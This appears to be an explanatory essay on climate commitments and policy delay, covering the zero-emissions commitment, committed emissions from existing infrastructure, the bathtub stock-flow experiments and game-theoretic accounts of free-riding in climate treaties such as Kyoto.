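When net emissions reach zero, two processes push the surface temperature in opposite directions. The deep ocean has not finished warming, so it still draws heat from the surface. As it warms, it draws less heat, and the surface warms. Meanwhile, land and ocean keep absorbing CO2, because the air holds more than it would if all three were in balance. With less CO2, the atmosphere traps less heat, which cools the surface.

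*A normalised framework for the Zero Emissions Commitment* (Williams, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) gives the average energy flows for nine climate models. At net zero, forcing was 3.1 watts per square metre. Of this, 1.1 watts went into heating the planet, and the warmer surface radiated the other 2.0 back to space. Some 70 to 90 years later, forcing had fallen to 2.4 watts because the share of emitted carbon still in the air had dropped from about half to a third. But the planet's heat uptake had fallen almost as much, to 0.5 watts, so the surface was still radiating 1.9 extra watts. Since this extra radiation depends on how much the surface has warmed, the temperature had hardly changed.

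*Is there warming in the pipeline?* (MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues, 2020) is the largest comparison of models. In 18 models, CO2 concentrations rose by 1% a year until total emissions reached 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon (nearly 3,700 billion tonnes of CO2), about 40% more than people have emitted so far. Emissions then stopped at once. Fifty years later, the temperature had changed by an average of −0.07°C, but individual models ranged from 0.36°C of cooling to 0.29°C of warming. The models diverged further after that, with some warming for centuries and others cooling substantially, so the near-zero average is a reasonable guide only to the first few decades.

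The abrupt stop probably exaggerates the changes, because emissions in that experiment were far above today's level when they ended. In *flat10MIP*, Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues (2025) had models emit a steady 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, close to the present rate, for a century before stopping. The temperature change 50 years after the stop, whether up or down, was on average 30% smaller than in the older experiment. If emissions decline gradually, temperature also changes less after net zero, because part of the adjustment happens before then.

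In the preprint *Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment into thermal warming pipeline*, Sanderson, Sandstad and colleagues (2026) examined why the models disagree by fitting a simple model to ten detailed ones. On average, the slow warming of the ocean added 0.22°C over 50 years, and the fall in atmospheric CO2 removed 0.23°C. The ocean's contribution varied about twice as much between models as that of CO2, so better estimates of the climate's sensitivity and of how fast the deep ocean warms would narrow the range most. Williams and colleagues also count the land's uptake of carbon among the main sources of disagreement. This may be the safer view, because the ten models in the preprint cover only part of the range of ways land ecosystems could behave.

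How much the temperature changes after emissions stop also depends on how warm the world is by then. Watanabe and Watanabe (2026), in *Understanding mechanisms of the Zero Emission Commitment using MIROC-ES2L*, stopped emissions in one model at various points between 2°C and 8°C of warming. The temperature tended to fall afterwards at the lower levels and to rise at the higher ones. Gibbs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *State Dependence of Zero Emissions Commitment (ZEC) in Multi-Model TIPMIP Simulations*, report preliminary results from several models. When emissions stopped at up to 2°C of warming, the temperature then stayed nearly constant, but above that most models showed continued warming. Present policies would take the world to 2.8°C by 2100, so delay could lengthen the physical lag as well as raise the temperature.

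The zero-emissions commitment covers only CO2. Burning coal and oil also releases sulphate particles, which reflect sunlight but fall out of the air within weeks. Ending fossil fuel use would therefore cause some warming at first, which a fall in methane would offset over the following decades. In most scenarios the two roughly cancel, although scientists are still uncertain about the effect of the particles.

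### Hansen's "warming in the pipeline"

In *Global warming in the pipeline* (2023), Hansen, Sato and colleagues calculate a much larger number, with today's greenhouse gases eventually warming the world by 10°C, or by 8°C after allowing for the cooling effect of airborne particles. The climate scientist Michael Mann objected on his website that the paper's title contradicts recent models, in which warming stops when carbon emissions reach zero.

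The two sides make different assumptions about future greenhouse gas levels. The 10°C figure assumes that greenhouse gases stay at their present level for many centuries, long enough for ice sheets to shrink and for the darker surface to absorb more sunlight. In the models Mann has in mind, CO2 begins to fall as soon as emissions stop. While a draft of the paper was circulating, Hansen complained in *Equilibrium Warming = Committed Warming?* (2023) that people on Twitter had taken 10°C as a prediction of committed warming. The published version states that a rapid end to greenhouse gas emissions would prevent most of this warming.

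There is also a real scientific disagreement. Hansen and colleagues estimate that a doubling of CO2 would cause 4.8°C of warming, before slow changes such as the loss of ice sheets, while the IPCC's best estimate is 3°C. But a higher sensitivity has surprisingly little effect on the zero-emissions commitment over 50 years. Suppose the world has warmed by T, and that this is a fraction r of the warming it would eventually reach at constant concentrations. The warming still to come at constant concentrations is then:

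T × (1/r − 1)

If T is 1.7°C and r is 0.6, about 1.1°C of warming is still to come at constant concentrations. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the deep ocean adjusts over roughly 440 years, so only about 11% of this, or 0.13°C, reaches the surface in the first 50 years. If emissions stop, the fall in CO2 offsets much or all of that 0.13°C. If r were 0.5, the constant-concentration commitment would rise by about half a degree, but the zero-emissions commitment after 50 years by only about 0.05°C. The assumption about concentrations therefore accounts for most of the apparent disagreement.

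However, climate sensitivity matters a great deal while emissions continue. Hansen and colleagues expect warming to pass 2°C before 2050 on the present course. In a later essay, *"A Miracle Will Occur" Is Not Sensible Climate Policy*, Hansen, Kharecha and Sato (2023) call even the 2°C goal dead if policy consists only of cutting emissions and removing a plausible amount of CO2. They accuse the IPCC of understating both the warming and the fossil fuel emissions in the pipeline.

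### Emissions from what people have already built

Davis, Caldeira and Matthews (2010), in *Future CO2 Emissions and Climate Change from Existing Energy Infrastructure*, estimated how much CO2 the world would emit if people used their existing power plants, factories and vehicles until they wore out and built no new ones that burn fossil fuels. The total was 496 billion tonnes between 2010 and 2060, with a range of 282 to 701 billion. That would have taken warming to about 1.3°C. They concluded that the most threatening sources of emissions did not exist yet.

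*Committed Emissions from Existing Energy Infrastructure Jeopardize 1.5 °C Climate Target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimates that existing energy infrastructure would emit 658 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2018 onward if it kept operating as it had in the past. Power plants planned or under construction would add another 188 billion. The IPCC's 2022 assessment gave almost the same figures.

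Committed emissions behave like a stock. New construction adds to them, and each year's emissions drain them. The world emitted about 280 billion tonnes of fossil CO2 between the two estimates, so the amount that new construction added is:

658 − 496 + 280 = 442

This figure is rough because the two studies used somewhat different methods, but it suggests that the machinery built in those eight years would eventually emit about 1.5 times as much as the world emitted over the same period. Yearly emissions figures would not have shown this.

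Part of the 658 billion tonnes has already been emitted. But fossil emissions were higher in 2025 than in 2018, so new construction has probably added back much of that amount. The table assumes that committed emissions are still about 658 billion tonnes and compares them with the 2026 carbon budgets.

| Warming limit, with an even chance of staying below it | Remaining budget, billion tonnes of CO2 | Years of emissions at the 2026 rate | Budget left after committed emissions, billion tonnes |
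|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 150 | 3.5 | −508 |
| 1.7°C | 510 | 12 | −148 |
| 2°C | 1,035 | 24 | 377 |

On this assumption, emissions from existing machinery would use up the budgets for 1.5°C and 1.7°C. They would leave 377 billion tonnes of the 2°C budget, which would have to cover deforestation and everything people have yet to build.

People can still reduce committed emissions, unlike the heat in the ocean. An owner can close a coal plant early, run it for fewer hours or fit equipment that captures its CO2. Tong and colleagues put committed emissions at 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes, depending on how long and how heavily people use their machines. Early closure costs money, though, and owners have reason to fight it. Committed emissions therefore show how much past investment a government must override to meet a target, rather than how much warming is unavoidable.

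The carbon budgets are uncertain too, because nobody knows exactly how much each tonne of CO2 warms the world. The IPCC's best estimate is 1.65°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon (likely range 1.0°C to 2.3°C), or about 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2. Calculations of the budgets usually also set the zero-emissions commitment, the further warming after emissions stop, at zero. If it were 0.19°C, which is one standard deviation in the comparison by MacDougall and colleagues, every budget would shrink by about 420 billion tonnes of CO2. That would eliminate the budget for 1.5°C and leave very little of the one for 1.7°C.

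### Why cuts take decades to show

CO2 warms the surface fairly soon after people emit it. Skeptical Science's *Stop emissions, stop warming* cites simulations in which warming from a single release of CO2 peaked after a median of about ten years. Avoiding that release reduces warming just as quickly, but the benefit is too small to see at first.

If world CO2 emissions fell by 5% a year from their 2026 level instead of staying flat, people would have emitted about 100 billion tonnes less after ten years, and the world would be less than 0.05°C cooler. After twenty years the differences would be about 340 billion tonnes and 0.15°C. A strong El Niño can change the global average temperature by 0.1°C or more in a single year, so natural fluctuations could easily hide the benefit for the first decade and perhaps longer.

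In *Delayed Emergence of a Global Temperature Response After Emission Mitigation*, Samset, Fuglestvedt and Lund (2020) used climate simulations to estimate when emission cuts would show up in the global temperature record. Even if CO2 emissions had fallen by about 5% a year from 2020, the effect would not have become statistically clear until the 2040s.

*Detectability of Post-Net Zero Climate Changes and the Effects of Delay* (2025), by King, Alastrué de Asenjo and colleagues, seems at first to contradict this. The researchers used one climate model to end CO2 emissions at five-year intervals from 2030 to 2060, then followed each case for 1,000 years. A five-year delay made a detectable difference to global temperature and to the extent of sea ice at both poles. But the researchers could compare 30-year samples from two versions of the future, whereas voters see only one. The emissions in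 the model were also above today's, so the delay from 2030 to 2035 added about 275 billion tonnes of CO2.

The benefits of an emissions cut are even harder to see in local weather than in the global average. In the same simulations, a 30-year delay left no overlap in global temperature between the warmest years of one case and the coolest years of the other. For the hottest day of the year in Melbourne, the two cases differed statistically but still overlapped. People judge the climate largely by the weather where they live, so they have trouble noticing what a policy has achieved.

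The delay between cutting emissions and seeing the benefit weakens the feedback that elections normally provide. When a government raises fuel prices, voters notice within weeks. The climate benefit becomes visible some twenty years and several elections later, and even then only as warming that did not happen. Meanwhile temperatures keep rising, because lower emissions still add to the total, and opponents can point to the rise as proof that the policy failed. Emissions figures give quicker feedback because they appear every year, but a tonne of CO2 means little to most people.

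As early as 1982, E. E. David, the president of Exxon's research company, told a climate symposium that a feedback system with such a long lag fails "unless there is anticipation built into the loop". Hansen and colleagues quote the speech in *Global warming in the pipeline*. In climate policy, anticipation means acting on forecasts and measured emissions rather than waiting for the temperature record to confirm the forecasts.

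### What delay costs and what does not reverse

UNEP puts a figure on the cost of waiting in its *Emissions Gap Report 2026*. According to the Mail & Guardian, every five years of CO2 emissions at the present level add about 200 billion tonnes and raise peak warming by around 0.1°C. The IPCC's ratio gives nearly the same result:

200 × 0.45 / 1,000 = 0.09

Each year of delay therefore adds about 0.02°C of warming. This is much less than the natural year-to-year variation in temperature, but the increments accumulate and do not fade within a human lifetime. In simulations by King and colleagues, the difference between stopping emissions in 2030 and in 2060 was as clear after 900 years as at the start.

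If world fossil emissions had stayed at their 1990 level, people would have emitted roughly 300 billion tonnes less by 2025, judging from the figures for 1990, 2015 and 2025. The world would now be only a little over 0.1°C cooler. Much of the harm from delay since 1990 therefore comes from the failure to cut emissions, and not only from letting them grow.

Governments can still limit the overshoot of 1.5°C. In the lowest-overshoot pathway that UNEP assessed, warming peaks at about 1.7°C to 1.8°C around mid-century. UNEP gives a 66% chance of keeping the peak within that range and about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C or below by 2100. The return would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air this century, or about eight years of emissions, and storing it permanently. UNEP doubts whether this is possible on such a scale. By the IPCC's ratio of warming to CO2 emitted,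 removing that much would lower the temperature by only about 0.14°C, so the pathway presumably also relies on cuts in other gases, such as methane. Another five years of emissions at the present rate would add 200 billion tonnes to the amount that must be removed to reach the same temperature.

Removing CO2 may also cool the planet less than planners expect. *flat10MIP* tested climate models by removing CO2 from the air at the same rate it had been added, until cumulative emissions returned to zero. Two of the three simple climate models used in the IPCC's latest assessment tended to show more cooling during removal than any of the detailed models. Studies of overshoot often use simple models because they are quick to run, so some projections of a return to 1.5°C may be too optimistic.

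Even a successful return would not restore the earlier climate. In the average of the nine models that Williams and colleagues examined, the planet was still absorbing half a watt of heat per square metre about 80 years after net zero, although the surface temperature had barely changed. Most of that heat enters the ocean and makes the water expand, so the sea keeps rising for centuries after the air stops warming. Melting ice sheets add to the rise. King and colleagues found detectable changes for centuries after net zero, including slow warming in many parts of the Southern Hemisphere. They used one of the two models in the 2026 preprint that keep warming after emissions stop, so other models may show smaller changes.

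UNEP warns that each fraction of a degree, and each year, above 1.5°C adds to the risk of irreversible damage to ice sheets, frozen ground, ocean circulation and coral reefs. Two paths that both end at 1.5°C in 2100 can therefore cause very different amounts of lasting damage, depending on how high the temperature rose before then and how long it stayed there.

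## The view that the problem was recognised too slowly

Governments could not have avoided the physical delay, but they also went decades without cutting emissions when they could have. The simplest explanation is that people failed to see the problem in time. CO2 is invisible and its effects were small at first, so anyone who waited for obvious damage would act late.

John Sterman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who studies how people manage complex systems, defends a strong version of this view. In *Communicating Climate Change Risks in a Skeptical World*, Sterman (2011) contrasts the scientific consensus with "widespread confusion, complacency and denial among policymakers and the public" and calls risk communication a major bottleneck.

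Slow recognition can mean that scientists are not yet confident there is a problem, that officials do not know what scientists have found, or that the public does not understand the problem well enough to accept costly policies. Each group recognised the climate problem at a different time, so slow recognition may explain the delay in one period but not in another.

### Scientific confidence from 1990 to 2021

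Government representatives approve the summaries of the IPCC's assessments line by line, so the wording reflects what states have accepted as well as what scientists believe. In 1990, the IPCC's *Policymakers Summary* stated that "unequivocal detection" of a stronger greenhouse effect was not likely for a decade or more. Carbon Brief's *IPCC* lists the later statements side by side. The probabilities in the table are those the IPCC assigns to its terms.

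| Year | IPCC judgement on human influence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Unequivocal detection is at least a decade away | None |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a "discernible human influence" | None |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | Above 66% |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases "very likely" caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | Above 90% |
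| 2013 | Human influence is "extremely likely" to be the dominant cause of that warming | Above 95% |
| 2021 | Human influence on warming is "unequivocal" | A statement of fact |

The IPCC had used the word "unequivocal" before 2021, as Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal" on human-caused warming* (2021) points out. In 2007, for example, it called the warming itself unequivocal, but not yet the human cause.

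In 1992, officials who wanted proof that humans were changing the climate did not have it. The IPCC first reported a discernible human influence in 1995, and states did not agree on binding emissions limits until 1997. This sequence fits the view that scientific doubt held governments back.

But these statements all concern whether people had already changed the climate by a detectable amount. This is harder to establish than whether more CO2 will warm the planet, because natural variation can hide a small warming for decades. A government that waited for detection would therefore act only after the harm had begun. The IPCC was already certain in 1990 that emissions would strengthen the greenhouse effect, and it calculated that keeping CO2 at its 1990 concentration would require an immediate cut of more than 60% in human emissions.

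Emissions growth also did not slow as scientists became more certain. Fossil emissions grew fastest in the 2000s, when the IPCC went from calling it "likely" to "very likely" that humans had caused most of the recent warming. China's industrial boom explains much of that growth, so the comparison is rough. Still, if doubt about the science had been the main obstacle, reducing it should have made more difference.

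### What officials knew

Neither the 1965 warning nor the Charney report proposed cutting emissions, so slow recognition is a good explanation for inaction up to about 1988. Few officials had yet heard a clear case for burning less fossil fuel.

Slow recognition is a poorer explanation for the delay after the late 1980s. *Three Decades of Climate Mitigation* (Stoddard, Anderson et al., 2021) cites historical accounts in which influential industrialists, scientists and politicians agreed by then that climate change was a real concern and needed action. The United Nations General Assembly took up the subject in 1988, the year the IPCC was founded. Public awareness spread worldwide during the 1990s, although understanding was limited.

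### The bathtub experiments

The best evidence of limited understanding comes from *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change* (Sterman and Booth Sweeney, 2007), a study of 212 MIT graduate students in subjects such as science, engineering and economics. The students read a short description, based on an IPCC summary for policymakers, of how emissions add CO2 to the air and natural processes remove it. Some then saw a graph in which CO2 rose slightly above its 2000 level and stabilised, while others saw one in which it fell before stabilising. Each student had to draw the emissions and removals that would produce the graph they saw.

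The task requires no calculation. Emissions must exceed removals while the amount of CO2 is rising and equal them once it is steady. Yet 84% of the students drew lines that could not have produced the graph they saw, and 63% drew emissions above removals even after CO2 had levelled off. Sterman and Booth Sweeney compared this to "arguing a bathtub filled faster than it drains will never overflow".

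The students were probably matching patterns, assuming that if the graph of CO2 flattens, the graph of emissions flattens too. A moderate cut in emissions only slows the rise in CO2, and whatever people emitted before the cut has added to the warming. But someone who thinks that CO2 rises and falls with emissions will expect a cut to lower the concentration at once, so it seems safe to wait for proof of serious damage and then undo the problem by cutting emissions. According to Sterman and Booth Sweeney, surveys at the time found that most Americans saw climate change as a serious risk but thought that large cuts could wait for more evidence of harm. They suggest that this misconception may explain more of the low support for climate policy than impatience or doubts about the science.

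People make the same error with more familiar stocks. In *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009) found it in problems as simple as people entering and leaving a shop, and concluded that it is a fundamental error of reasoning.

Other researchers blame the way the experimenters asked the question, as the title of *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format* indicates. In *Knowing how and knowing when*, Sterner, Adawi and colleagues (2019) tested this with 214 people from 49 countries taking a free online course on sustainability. Only 21% chose correctly when given a choice of graphs instead of a blank one to draw on. They then asked some participants directly how emissions and uptake must relate for CO2 to stop rising, and 54% answered correctly. They asked others the same question about water in a bathtub, and 70% answered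 correctly.

Most people therefore seem to know the principle but fail to notice when it applies. That makes the error less fundamental than Cronin and colleagues supposed, but it may matter almost as much in politics, because voters usually read about emissions without being reminded of the bathtub analogy. Sterner and colleagues cite a *New York Times* writer who wondered in 2017 how CO2 could still be rising quickly when emissions had stopped growing.

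A short explanation does not do much to correct the error. In one group of 63 people, the share who chose the right graph rose from 22% to 30% after they read about the bathtub analogy, but that increase could easily be chance. Among people who had to answer a question about a bathtub, the share rose from 17% to 29%, which is only weakly significant. A longer exercise, the World Climate role-play, seems to work better. Participants act as negotiators and use a computer model to see how their pledges would affect the climate. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (2018) reports substantial gains in their understanding of accumulation.

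### Whether understanding changes policy preferences

Misunderstanding could have delayed climate policy only if it also reduced support for that policy. Sterner and colleagues note that earlier researchers had suggested this link without testing it. In their own sample, 167 people answered a question about policy, and 93% of them (about 155) wanted strong action immediately. Only about 45 people in the whole sample had chosen the right graph, so at least 110 of the 155 who wanted strong action had chosen a wrong one.

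People can thus support strong climate policy without understanding how CO2 accumulates. But the sample cannot show whether the misunderstanding makes other people less supportive, because nearly everyone who signs up for a sustainability course already favours action. *Knowing More than You Think* (Ferring and Reckermann, 2019) found no clear correlation between the error and opinions on cutting emissions among 131 engineering students in Gothenburg. This is weak evidence, because it is a master's thesis with a simple analysis, and Sterner supervised it.

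In the World Climate study, participants who came away with a stronger sense of urgency became more willing to act, but those who learned more about the climate did not. Sterner and colleagues acknowledge that other research links general knowledge of climate science with greater concern, but people can be concerned and still prefer to wait.

Information about climate policies seems to affect public support for them more than information about the climate does. *Fighting Climate Change*, by Stantcheva and colleagues, surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries and showed some of them short educational videos. Videos about the effects of climate change did not increase support for climate policies, but videos explaining how the policies worked did. Support depended on whether people thought a policy would reduce emissions, hurt poor households, or hurt their own household.

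Explaining a policy does not always increase support for it. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Grossmann (2025) gave German property owners detailed information about a 2023 law that phases out fossil fuel heating, including its costs, requirements and timetable. The owners learned the facts but became no more likely to support the law or to plan a switch to cleaner heating. Their existing environmental attitudes predicted their responses much better than the information did. The two results are compatible if some people oppose a policy because they misunderstand it and others because they understand what it will cost them.

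### Misjudging other people's support

People may also recognise the problem but wrongly think that few others are willing to act on it. Andre, Boneva and colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries with 92% of the world's population for *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (2024). Most national samples had about 1,000 people. Interviewers telephoned people in rich countries and visited them in poor ones, according to a University of Bonn press release, *Global survey shows broad majority of global population supports climate action* (2024).

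Andre and colleagues found that 69% of people would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, 86% thought that people in their country should try to fight it, and 89% wanted their government to do more. They also asked people what share of others in their country would give the 1%. According to Our World in Data, a research and statistics website, the average guess was 43%, and people underestimated the true share in every country.

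A misperception this large could delay action. Many people will contribute only if they expect others to, and a politician who underestimates public support will be reluctant to propose a carbon tax. But respondents who say they would give up 1% of their income don't actually have to pay it, so they may exaggerate their willingness. If they do, their guesses about others may be closer to the truth than the 69% figure. The survey is also too recent to show what people believed about one another in the 1990s.

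Correcting the misperception has had modest effects so far. *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation* reports an experiment in which 2,688 Americans were shown videos that corrected their beliefs about others' support, explained the policy, or did both. Support rose at first but fell back within months, and viewers did not give more to environmental causes. Doing both did reduce strong opposition by over 20%, and that effect lasted. This could matter where a determined minority blocks a policy, but it is much less than one would expect if misjudging others' support were the main obstacle.

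### Knowing the risk and knowing when to act

The main objection to blaming slow recognition is that emissions kept rising after governments formally accepted the problem in the 1992 climate convention. Stoddard and colleagues report that annual CO2 emissions from fossil fuels and cement were about 60% above the 1990 level in 2018. They conclude that the common thread in the failure was power, including that of vested interests, rather than a lack of warning. They favoured co-authors who were willing to criticise orthodox views, which may have made that conclusion more likely but does not affect the emissions figure.

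A defender of the recognition view can reply that knowing a risk exists is different from knowing how soon one must act. A minister could have sincerely signed the convention in 1992 while believing that cuts could wait until the damage was clearer. The bathtub experiments make this plausible. If most MIT graduate students misjudge how CO2 accumulates, many ministers and voters probably do too.

Misunderstanding of how CO2 accumulates is a weak explanation for governments' delay. The IPCC told them in 1990 how large a cut in emissions would stabilise the concentration of CO2, and the foreword to the Charney report had warned against waiting in 1979. Some ministers may still have missed the point, just as people in the experiment by Sterner and colleagues read the explanation and then chose the wrong graph. But governments have advisers to explain such things, and nobody has shown that ministers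 who understood accumulation better cut emissions sooner.

The reply is more convincing for voters. Many of them did think action could wait, and politicians had little to gain from imposing costs on people who saw no hurry. But studies so far have not shown that the bathtub error was why they thought so. Organised campaigns also created some of the public's doubt, so slow recognition was partly a result of resistance by incumbents.

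Public recognition has since become widespread, but correction still lags. Nearly nine in ten people surveyed by Andre and colleagues wanted their governments to do more, yet fossil emissions reached a record in 2025.

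## The view that states waited for one another

Governments may have delayed cutting emissions, even where they understood the problem well enough and voters wanted action, because each stood to gain from free-riding on the others' cuts.

### Why each country gains by waiting

Suppose the world consists of 20 equal countries, and each can cut its emissions by one unit. Each cut costs the country that makes it 10 and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of 1. A country that acts alone therefore loses 9. If all 20 act, each pays 10 and receives 20, so each gains 10. But a country gains 19 if the other 19 act and it does nothing. Whatever the others do, a country is 9 better off if it doesn't act. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

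Real countries differ in size, and a large one keeps more of the benefit of its own emissions cuts. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) uses a simple model in which a country that considers only its own interest sets a carbon price in proportion to its share of the world economy. A country with 5% of world output would price a tonne of CO2 at 5% of the damage it does worldwide. Given the actual sizes of economies, the average price would be about 12% of the level best for all countries together, so free-riding should weaken climate policy but not eliminate it.

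Governments sometimes said openly that they were waiting for one another. The economist Scott Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, writes that in 1992 the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy on condition that other rich countries adopted it too. They refused, and the Community dropped the tax. Before Kyoto it offered to cut emissions by 15% on similar terms, and settled for 8%. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to meet the 1988 Toronto target on their own, and none did. These cases fit the free-rider argument, although a government facing opposition at home can also use a condition that others are sure to refuse as an excuse for not acting.

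### Playing for the climate in a laboratory

Experimenters have tested how people cooperate when real money is at stake. The best-known game comes from Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Six students each start with €40. In each of ten rounds, they anonymously pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account, knowing what the others paid in the previous round. If the account reaches €120, half of the group's starting money, all six keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they have a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing what they have left, depending on the version. The money from successful groups paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*.

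A player who pays a fair share of €20 in a successful group keeps €20. If nobody pays anything, each player keeps an average of €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. Cooperation therefore makes the players richer only at the highest risk.

At 90% risk, five of the ten groups reached the target, and Inter Press Service reports that they barely made it. At the lower risks, groups generally failed. Most unsuccessful groups missed the target narrowly. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* describes this as the worst possible outcome, since the players had contributed nearly the full amount and still faced the loss.

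Failing made financial sense when the risk was 10%, but not when it was 90%. Milinski told Inter Press Service that people do not act rationally even to protect their own interest. But distrust would be enough to explain the result. A player who expects the group to fall short has no reason to keep paying, and if several players stop for that reason, the group does fall short.

The game's success rate depends on the stakes and the rules, so it can't support the forecast that Popular Science (2008) drew from it, that humans have a fifty-fifty chance of cooperating on climate. The target took half of the players' money, a far larger share than climate policy would take of a country's income. Governments also answer to voters and firms, differ greatly in wealth and negotiate for years. The game is still good evidence that incentives and distrust can make a group fail without ignorance or powerful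 opponents, because the students knew the danger, could afford to prevent it and faced no lobbying from oil companies. No experiment with students can settle whether incentives and distrust had this effect in climate policy, because that requires evidence about states.

### Why an uncertain threshold makes waiting worse

Nobody knows exactly how much warming would cause an ice sheet to collapse, and this kind of uncertainty creates different incentives from those in Milinski's game, where players knew the exact amount they had to pay.

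Suppose the 20 countries also face a catastrophe that would cost each of them 100, and they know that preventing it requires all 20 to abate. If 19 have acted, the last country pays 10, avoids a loss of 100 and receives the usual benefit of 1, so it gains 91 by acting. Now suppose the countries don't know how many of them must abate, and every number from 1 to 20 is equally likely. One more country's abatement lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, which is worth 5 to that country. Including the usual benefit of 1, it gains 6 but pays 10, so it is better off waiting.

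If scientists can narrow the range to between 11 and 20, each country's abatement lowers the risk by a tenth once ten others have acted. That reduction is worth 10, or 11 with the usual benefit, so a country again gains slightly by acting.

Experiments by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg show a similar pattern. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), groups were almost certain to avoid a catastrophe when they knew where the threshold was. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when groups didn't know where the threshold was. In later experiments, published in 2014, cooperation recovered only when the threshold was known to within a small range. A known threshold makes cooperation easier but does not guarantee it, since half of Milinski's groups failed even though they knew the threshold and faced a 90% risk.

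*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews experiments in which even an uncertain threshold led to more cooperation than none. Governments therefore probably gained something by aiming to avoid "dangerous" climate change rather than just to reduce warming. But governments chose the 1.5°C limit themselves and know that no catastrophe is certain to begin there, so it cannot give them the same incentive to cooperate that a known threshold gave the players.

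Research can reduce such uncertainty, but someone has to pay for it. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) modelled groups of eight simulated players who could pay to learn the exact threshold before deciding whether to contribute. Players tended to copy whoever earned more. When the information cost a tenth as much as contributing, groups succeeded more often at nearly every level of risk. When it cost as much as contributing, few players bought it and groups did worse than when no information was for sale.

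The simulated groups did better when buyers shared what they learned, because one informed member could guide all eight. But players then free-rode by leaving others to buy the information. False reports that no contributions were necessary lowered the success rate, in some cases almost to zero, until the researchers removed their source. The players followed a few fixed rules, so the results are little evidence of how governments behave. The price of information is also a minor obstacle for governments, because they all receive the IPCC's assessments. They struggle because many climate thresholds cannot yet be located, however much they spend.

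### Treaties that have to enforce themselves

Unlike Milinski's players, states can sign a treaty. But no court can make a state join a treaty, and few can make it comply, so the treaty has to give its members their own reasons to stay. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, worked out how many countries would join under this condition.

In his model, treaty members decide together, and they abate only if this leaves them better off than if they all stopped. In the example of 20 countries, with no catastrophe to prevent, ten members would each pay 10 and receive 10, so they would gain nothing. Eleven members would each gain 1. If one of the eleven left, the other ten would stop abating and the leaver would lose its gain, so none of them leaves. A twelfth country would gain 2 by joining, but it already receives 11 without paying anything, so it stays out.

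Now suppose that each unit of abatement gives every country 4 instead of 1. Three members are enough to make the treaty worthwhile, since each receives 12 and pays 10. If a fourth country joined and then left, the other three would keep abating because they would still gain. They therefore can't credibly threaten to stop if the fourth leaves, and the treaty stays at three members. The table gives the results, counting the gains of members and outsiders together.

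| Benefit of one unit to each country | Treaty members | Total gain with the treaty | Total gain if all 20 act | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 1 | 11 | 110 | 200 | 55% |
| 4 | 3 | 210 | 1,400 | 15% |

A treaty can keep all 20 countries as members only when they have very little to gain from it. Barrett concludes that countries cooperate least when the world most needs them to.

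Countries deal with one another year after year, so they could agree that if one cheats, all will stop abating for ever. But carrying out this threat would hurt the countries that made it, and they would soon prefer to forgive the cheat and start again. The threat would therefore do little to deter a country that foresaw this. When Barrett allows only punishments that the other countries would want to carry out, full cooperation in the first version of the example is still possible among at most 11 countries.

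When countries can also choose how much to abate, the treaty may be smaller still. A chapter from FAO, the United Nations food agency, gives an example with ten equal countries. Only three form a stable treaty, and each triples its abatement. The world's total gain is 38,000 without a treaty, 57,200 with this one, and 200,000 if all ten cooperate, so the treaty achieves about 12% of the possible improvement. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) reached the same general conclusion from two different models.

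Negotiators can attract more members by asking less of each. Nearly every state belongs to the 1992 climate convention, and Barrett notes that compliance is perfect, but the convention does not require anyone to cut emissions. When the potential gains are large, these models therefore predict treaties that either have few members or require little of them.

Other economists dispute how general this result is. Karp and Simon (2012) argue that it depends on the cost and benefit formulas earlier researchers chose, and identify conditions in which a large treaty is stable even though the gains are large. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, find that a small coalition can grow large over time if its members cooperate only partially. The models therefore give better grounds for thinking that broad, demanding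 treaties are difficult than for thinking they are impossible. They also treat each country as a single decision-maker, which leaves out the domestic conflicts that shape national policy.

### Kyoto, Paris and decision by consensus

The Kyoto Protocol required few countries to cut their emissions. After the United States rejected it, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for their forests before they would ratify, so the US rejection also weakened the other countries' commitments.

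Kyoto's main penalty relied on countries to punish themselves. A country that emitted 100 tonnes over its limit in the first period had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next. But as Barrett points out, its limit for the next period needed its consent, so it could insist on a loose one or refuse to take part. The other members could also bar it from trading permits, but this would have changed the price of permits and hurt some of the countries that had complied, so the members had reason not to do it.

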